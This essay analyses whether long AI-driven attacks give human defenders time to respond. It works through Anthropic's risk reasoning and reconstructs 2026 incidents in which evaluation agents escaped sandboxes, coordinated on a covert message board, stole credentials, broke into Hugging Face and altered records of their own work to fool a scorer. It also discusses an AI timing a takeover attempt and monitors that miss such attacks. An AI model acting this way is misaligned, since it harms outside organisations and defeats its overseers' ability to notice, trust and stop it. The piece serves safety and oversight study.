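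Other attackers rely on speed. CrowdStrike (2026), another security company, measured how long criminals took to spread from the first computer they entered to others on the same network. The average in 2025 was 29 minutes, and the fastest took 27 seconds. Criminal groups also specialise, with one breaking in and another doing the damage. Kutscher (2026), in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, reports that the median time between the break-in and the hand-off to the second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant doesn't attribute the 2025 breaches directly to AI, so most of these attacks were probably carried out by people using good software.

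Speed matters because an alarm is useless if nobody can respond before the decisive step. Suppose a security team needs 30 minutes to respond, and an attack has 100 evenly spaced steps with a 5% chance of being noticed at each. If the attack lasts 100 minutes, the team can use an alarm from any of the first 70 steps and has a 97% chance of getting one. If it lasts 40 minutes, only the first 25 steps leave enough time to respond, and the chance falls to 72%. If it lasts 25 minutes, no alarm can come early enough. An agent that issues one command per second would finish in under two minutes, so only automatic defences could stop it.

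### An attacker that chooses its moment

The formula gives an attack fixed odds of success and ignores the attacker's choice of when to act. An AI that understood those odds could wait until they were good. If it judged them correctly and acted only when it had at least a 90% chance of success, the defenders would stop, on average, at most one in ten of the attacks that took place, however many steps each one had.

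Mowshowitz expects something like this. People often hold back from a move that would expose them until they are about to lose the option or feel almost certain of success. A model clever enough to understand the downsides might likewise wait to attempt a takeover until well after it first became able to. A long record without attempts would then be weak evidence that the next, more capable model won't make one.

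Good defences help even against a patient AI, because they make it wait, and people can use that time to improve the defences. The AI might also misjudge its chances, or act early because it expects a successor to replace it.

How much a long attack helps the defenders also depends on what happens after a failed attempt. The attacker in the Lockheed Martin case tried three times in three weeks, apparently with few consequences. If a blocked attempt has no consequences, an attacker with a 20% chance of success on each try has about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. Lockheed Martin improved its odds by studying each failed attempt. AI developers could learn more from failed attempts than the AI does, because an agent often starts each episode with no memory of the last one. Developers would lose that advantage if agents left notes for one another, or if later training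 taught the model which attempts had failed.

### Anthropic's argument from repeated attempts

In its August *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that it would probably catch a model that caused reversible harm through the company's own use of AI, because the model would have to try more than once. The argument excludes diffuse sandbagging and misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive, meaning that it affects the model's behaviour in many kinds of situations. Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that it would prevent harm from such misalignment. Mowshowitz disagrees even with that, because staff are unlikely to have countered something they failed to detect.

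Anthropic argues that a model that acts harmfully would probably do so several times, that many of those attempts would happen where monitors could see them, that the monitors would probably catch at least one, and that staff would then prevent the catastrophe. So the defence also depends on several things all happening. Even if each of the four happened 90% of the time, given the ones before it, all four would happen only about 66% of the time.

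The claim about repeated attempts is reasonable for a model with a steady inclination to misbehave, since a developer runs a huge number of episodes with the same weights. It is less convincing for a model that misbehaves only when it has a lot to gain. Mowshowitz points out that context-dependent misalignment could depend on the potential gain, or on the model's confidence that it isn't being tested.

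Monitors also have to cover the places where attempts occur, and Anthropic acknowledges that its coverage remains incomplete. The gaps matter more if attempts cluster in one poorly monitored part of the company's systems than if they are spread randomly across them.

Even when staff see an attempt, they may not recognise it as one. Mowshowitz doubts that dangerous misalignment would look clearly different from the lesser kinds that developers already detect and tolerate. If an agent ignores a restriction in order to finish its task, staff may add the incident to a long list of similar cases without establishing what it meant.

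The last step depends on Anthropic doing what is necessary once it knows about a problem. For code backdoors, Anthropic similarly promises to invest whatever resources the problem requires. Mowshowitz wants it to specify in advance how it would respond to each kind of discovery. That seems right, because a company under pressure to release a product has an incentive to accept the mildest explanation of an ambiguous result.

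Several of these claims also depend on models being poor at secretly undermining oversight. Suppose staff initially put the chance that a model is seriously misaligned at 10%, then see nothing suspicious for six months. If they had a 90% chance of noticing such misalignment, their estimate should fall to about 1%, but if they had only a 30% chance, it should fall to about 7%. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is probably right that current models lack a strong ability to undermine oversight secretly, but he expects this to become less true over time.

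### Seven runs that nobody interrupted

Anthropic (2026) has since published better evidence on whether it would notice. It re-examined the three break-ins that its retrospective review had found, and reported a fourth. In each case the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The incidents involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

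In the most serious case, Mythos 5 looked for money to pay for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. When that failed, it found a free email service and published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed the package. The model then used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

This attack took many steps, and the model never tried to conceal its actions. Yet nobody noticed until the July review of about 141,000 old transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, and staff found the fourth incident in August while assembling material for METR. It had happened in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months, longer than Mandiant's median for espionage.

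Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity, which is fairly reassuring about the rest of those records. A search like this can find almost any amount of past misbehaviour if the records are complete. But it happens months later, when it can only help with harm that people can still undo.

Working out what the incidents meant took even longer. On July 30, Anthropic described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. Researchers later re-ran Mythos 5 from several points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real changed its actions little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the earlier context, were much more likely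 to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had reasoned in a biased way that justified continuing.

The company had the full transcripts and could rerun the model as often as it liked, but its first explanation was still more innocent than the one it eventually reached. Investigators with only partial records, or with a model that lied to them, would have a much harder job.

Anthropic also tested whether its current defences would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors caught them reliably, but one newer set of monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it relied on the model's mistaken statement that nothing was real. The checks at Bybit had a similar weakness, since the staff all looked at the same altered page.

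The incidents are good evidence that a long attack can run from start to finish without anyone using the chances to stop it. They are weak evidence that a model would plan a takeover, because these models were pursuing the hacking exercise they had been given and Anthropic found no sign of wider goals.

### When the first success is final

The argument from repeated attempts doesn't work for irreversible harm, because catching a later attempt doesn't help if an earlier one has already succeeded. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of succeeding, a 40% chance of being caught and a 40% chance of failing unnoticed, and the model keeps trying until staff catch it. If the harm is reversible, staff will almost certainly catch the model eventually and can then repair the damage. If the harm is irreversible, staff have to catch the model before its first success, and they have a two-in-three chance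 of doing so.

Anthropic treats irreversible threats separately, arguing that it would contain an escaped copy or a rogue deployment before catastrophe followed. On this argument, the defenders' chances to respond come during the long period after the model has gained its foothold. Mowshowitz accepts that staff would probably detect a rogue deployment as Anthropic defines it, because the definition requires so much. But the definition therefore excludes shorter or smaller deployments, which might also do irreversible harm.

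In February, Anthropic called the risk from sabotage "very low but not negligible". In August, it called the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings "low", though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Anthropic raised its overall rating because recent cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain. According to ai.rud.is, the main cause was the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests in late July, whose transcripts Anthropic had not yet reviewed when it published the new rating.

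It seems sensible to raise a risk rating when events cast doubt on the reasoning behind it, even before anyone has found the faulty step. Mowshowitz goes further and would be inclined to call the risk "medium". He also notes that Anthropic rated one component, the risk that somebody deliberately engineers misalignment, as "low", which makes it hard to see how the total could have been "very low". But the labels aren't strictly defined, so part of this disagreement may be about what they mean.

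Anthropic is also becoming less able to measure what its models can do. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it is less confident in its assessment of Model 2 because its most concrete tests no longer capture increases in capability. A developer that can't tell how reliably a model completes difficult tasks also can't tell how likely the model is to fail at some step of a long attack.

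Human oversight is changing too. Anthropic wrote in February that serious sabotage would be very unlikely if models were unreliable at complex work and people were heavily involved in reviewing it. It said sabotage would be highly plausible if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, depending on the models' goals and how closely they were monitored. People still reviewed Anthropic's shared code in February, but by August AI was doing most of those reviews, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the company's description.

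## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI's staff saw warning signs at least three times before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, whose website hosts shared AI models and datasets. The first sign came more than six weeks before the break-in. The attack took thousands of steps, so it is a good test of how much an attack's length helps defenders.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to keep them off the internet and away from each other. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack used an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest used the publicly available GPT-5.6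 Sol.

### Six weeks of warnings

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the behaviour back to the spring. On May 8, an agent in training was working on a spreadsheet task that relied on online documents it couldn't open. It tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal server that supplied software packages. Four days later, another agent left a note on that server asking for a file it needed. Other agents found the notes and added their own, turning the server into an unplanned message board. By May 26, some agents had reached the internet.

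Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw agents going online without permission. OpenAI does not describe any attempt to stop them.

On June 26, agents gained administrator access to the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged scanning on the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

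Late on July 4, the agents' heavy use of the server knocked it offline. Responders investigated on July 5 and found that agents had gained administrator access to it. They shut it down, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running early on July 6. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

The new agents got online quickly. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, date the first agents in their records to about 21:00 UTC on July 7. OpenAI's log shows agents reaching an outside website about three hours later, at 00:06 on July 8. By that evening they had a new message board. Rebuilding the server had deleted the old messages, but OpenAI had trained the research model while the first board was in use. The model still tended to look for ways to communicate.

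### From the message board to the break-in

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the new board between July 8 and July 13. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that may be impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

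On July 10, an agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face accounts on the public internet and posted them to the board. Early on Saturday, July 11, agents got one of Hugging Face's production servers to reveal internal data. At 16:07, they ran their own commands on a production server for the first time. Less than 13 hours after taking control of that server, they had administrator access across several clusters, which are groups of computers managed together.

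About 700 agents joined the attack. At its height, more than 90% of the agents active on the board were taking part. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one explained why it continued: "task impossible, peers doing it".

At about 01:30 on July 12, many of the agents stopped at once, including the most important organisers. Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process probably killed them. Nobody appears to have done this in response to the attack, so the defenders were lucky. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

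Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack. The reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, including the agents' preparations on other companies' systems. Hugging Face could include only the actions it recovered, so the true total may be higher.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, an alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI to investigate its agents again. It linked them to the intrusion on July 20, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack.

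### Which condition failed

According to the detection formula, somebody was almost certain to notice at least one of the 17,600 steps. People did notice several, but the attack's length could help them only if they also worked out what the agents were doing and intervened in time.

| Date | What people saw | What they did | What failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About May 26 | Agents using the message board and going online | No attempt to stop them that OpenAI describes | Intervention |
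| June 27 | Agents scanning the research network | Traced it to the evaluation and let it continue | Intervention |
| July 5 | An administrator-level compromise | Rebuilt the server and resumed evaluations two days later | Understanding what the agents were doing |
| July 11 to 13, at Hugging Face | Separate signs of an intrusion | Connected them late, then cut off access | Noticing early enough |
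| July 19 | Unusual account activity at OpenAI | Began stopping the evaluation the same day | Noticing, since the attack on Hugging Face was over |

The responders on June 27 knew which evaluation the agents belonged to and how the agents were getting around the network. OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the run continue. One likely reason is that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so an agent that scans a network may look as though it is doing its job. But OpenAI could have paused the run and restarted it later, so it didn't need proof of danger to justify a pause.

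On July 5 the staff quickly blocked the route the agents had used and reported the vulnerability to the company that makes the software, but they treated the problem mainly as a flaw in the server. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand why communication between the agents mattered. Two other groups of staff had already seen the board. OpenAI had plenty of evidence that its agents were working together against its controls, but the people deciding what to do next didn't have all of it.

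As a result, the agents that started on July 7 had the same reasons to cheat as before. Some of their tasks were still impossible, and they could still reach a shared server. OpenAI reports no further alert until July 19, so its monitoring did not meet the first condition during the attack.

Hugging Face's security systems produced alerts, but noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains that the systems didn't give them a high enough priority or connect them while the attack was happening. The busiest part of the attack also fell on a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a new system that notifies a responder of serious alerts within minutes on any day of the week.

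Once the team was looking at the evidence, it could tell fairly quickly that the attacker was an AI. According to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the company, later said that the number of simultaneous attempts made this clear. Some of the attempts were clumsy, but no ordinary human intruder would have made so many at once.

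Hugging Face didn't know whose AI agents were attacking it, so it couldn't ask anyone to switch them off and had to block their access one route at a time. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the agents rebuilt their access whenever the defenders closed a route. OpenAI could have ended the attack by stopping its own evaluation, but it didn't yet know about the attack.

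### What six hours cost

The agents took roughly 160 actions an hour over the recovered period, so a six-hour delay would have given them time for nearly 1,000 more. On July 11 they took 7,677 actions, or about 320 an hour, and the same delay that day would have allowed almost 2,000.

These totals overstate the damage, because most of the actions failed, according to Hugging Face's account as reported by Fortune (2026). But the agents could try many approaches and quickly replace the ones that failed, while the defenders had to sort through evidence from all of them. A longer attack therefore gave Hugging Face more chances to notice something, but also much more evidence to review.

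The events of July 11 give a better idea of how much a delay could matter. Suppose Hugging Face had noticed the first command at 16:07 and needed six hours to respond. By 22:07, the agents had full control of at least one machine and had taken keys to the company's private code and internal network, along with a working login for its messaging system. According to noze, they didn't obtain the credential that gave them administrator access across several clusters until 22:43. A six-hour response would have prevented that step with about half an hour to spare, but an eight-hour response would have been too late.

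OpenAI also had a delay on July 19. The alert came at 12:03, but responders didn't begin stopping the runs until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of a machine underneath the package server. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), those secrets included credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used them to interfere with the tool, but an AI trying to hide from its developer would want that access. One agent finished its assigned task at 17:34, three minutes before responders began stopping the runs.

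OpenAI had two weeks between the June 27 alert and the first breach of Hugging Face's servers, and six days after it found the compromised package server. People could have stopped the evaluation during that time. A comment at Astral Codex Ten quotes Mowshowitz as saying that all of this happened "far too fast for a human-driven response", but that seems right only about the weekend of July 11.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of agents' written reasoning. It says the new system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have helped, but the company had already failed to act on earlier alerts, so a new rule about pausing may matter more. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive. Under that rule, the staff on June 27 would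 have needed a good reason to let the run continue.

### What could be undone

Because the models ran on OpenAI's own computers, the company could stop all training and use of the research model, and did so on July 25. By July 23, staff had reported that all work involving that family of models was shut down, but they found another version and shut it down on July 29.

Most of the damage to computer systems was reversible. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and it disabled 311 areas of the package server that the agents had used for messages. The agents also gained the ability to change Hugging Face's private code, but the company found no unauthorised changes left in it and no tampering with its public models and datasets.

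Replacing credentials works only if the defenders know which ones the attacker has. According to noze, a simple search of Hugging Face's logs initially found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Until the company found the rest, it could have replaced many credentials and still left the attacker with a way back in.

OpenAI had a similar problem. On July 19, agents using a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the rebuilt package server without repeating the work of the earlier attack. So ending an agent's run doesn't necessarily end its effects, even if the agent never meant to help a successor.

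Nobody can undo the copying of private data. The agents obtained five customers' datasets connected with the hacking tests and downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. OpenAI can delete the copies it finds, but agents had also placed some of the material in public locations, where somebody else might have copied it. Wolf says the agents stole no critical data. If so, the irreversible loss did limited harm. The same access to a company that stored medical records or a frontier model's weights could have been far more serious, and replacing the credentials afterwards would not have reversed the loss.

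### How close was it to a takeover?

After the investigation, Cotra wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier. The earlier cases typically involved one agent that changed a test or read an answer file. In this incident, hundreds of agents worked together for days on ways to cheat, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information that would help the others.

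Her percentage is an impression of how far the behaviour had moved, not a forecast of a 50% chance of takeover. She thinks another change of that size could lead agents to set up a lasting hidden foothold inside an AI company, the first step in her route to takeover. That is plausible, but the remaining steps may include the hardest ones. These agents didn't have to stay hidden for months or defeat people who were trying to remove them from every system.

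OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) emphasises that the models were running with reduced safeguards. In later tests, the company found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym. It also found that a second AI that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run it tested.

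This is good evidence that an ordinary customer's agent is much less likely to behave this way. It is less reassuring about OpenAI's own research, where the company runs its newest models before it knows what they can do. A hundredfold reduction from 700 attackers would still leave seven, and one agent found the credentials that started the attack. But seven agents might never have built a busy message board, so the reduction in harm could be more than a hundredfold.

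The agents' motives make the incident look less like an attempted takeover. They believed an automated scorer would read the records of their work and reject any answer obtained by cheating. Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour for recruitment and found that 97 were interested in the scorer. They hoped material at Hugging Face would show them how to fool the scorer. Hugging Face had thought they came mainly to steal the solutions.

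OpenAI's scorer didn't read those records. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a general way to work out the correct answers. They could have submitted those for full marks without attacking anyone.

The agents seldom tried to deceive people. Investigators found that some had altered the records of their own work, in about 7% of the transcripts, but the changes they noticed were small, obvious tests aimed at the scorer. They found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to avoid human attention. They found no case in which an agent alerted a person to the attack, and only three to six in which one considered it. One agent refused to join because it thought the activity was malicious. Another held back from rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using stolen credentials.

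The agents took over computers and collected credentials, and 66 of the 100 showed a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials. These actions were zero-sum by Shlegeris's definition and could easily look like an attempt to gain power, but the agents seem to have wanted the access mostly to pass a test. The case can't show whether they would have kept it for a larger purpose, because nobody gave them one and most stopped running within days.

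It also can't show whether they would have done something much worse to get a better score. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave out that question, along with how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. The investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents using that model had joined the attack. They found several mistakes in its analysis and expect there are others. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators say they noted in the text any removal that was important to their conclusions.

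Even so, the case is a poor reason to feel safe from an AI that does want power. Such an AI would have strong reason to avoid people's attention, while these agents used a server so heavily that it crashed. The agents were therefore easier to detect than a careful attacker would be, and OpenAI's staff still didn't stop the attack.

### When Claude mistook real systems for an exercise

Anthropic found comparable break-ins in its own hacking exercises. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude didn't have to break out of a sandbox, and its instructions wrongly said that it had no internet access. The false instructions explain why it attacked real systems at first, but not why some runs continued. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in all four runs involving Claude Opus 4.7, the model eventually recognised that its target was a real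 company but never stopped for that reason. In two of those runs, it decided that the company must be part of the exercise. A newer research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but ended the attack on its own when it later realised that the company was real.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. That description fits the research model's run better than Opus 4.7's four runs. OpenAI's agents are harder to excuse, because many of them wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task.

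Defenders also failed at different points in the two cases. OpenAI's staff saw several warning signs but didn't stop the agents. Anthropic noticed nothing at the time, and neither did the two affected organisations it was initially able to reach. The research model's decision to stop was useful, but it came after the break-in and depended entirely on the model's own judgment.

More such incidents may remain unpublished. By mid-November 2026, California had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI ran models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment without enough oversight. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted it lost control of agents during testing in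 more than 80 incidents but made only 27 public, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*. If that is true, the public knows about no more than a third of these incidents and can't tell how often OpenAI's staff noticed a problem early and stopped it.
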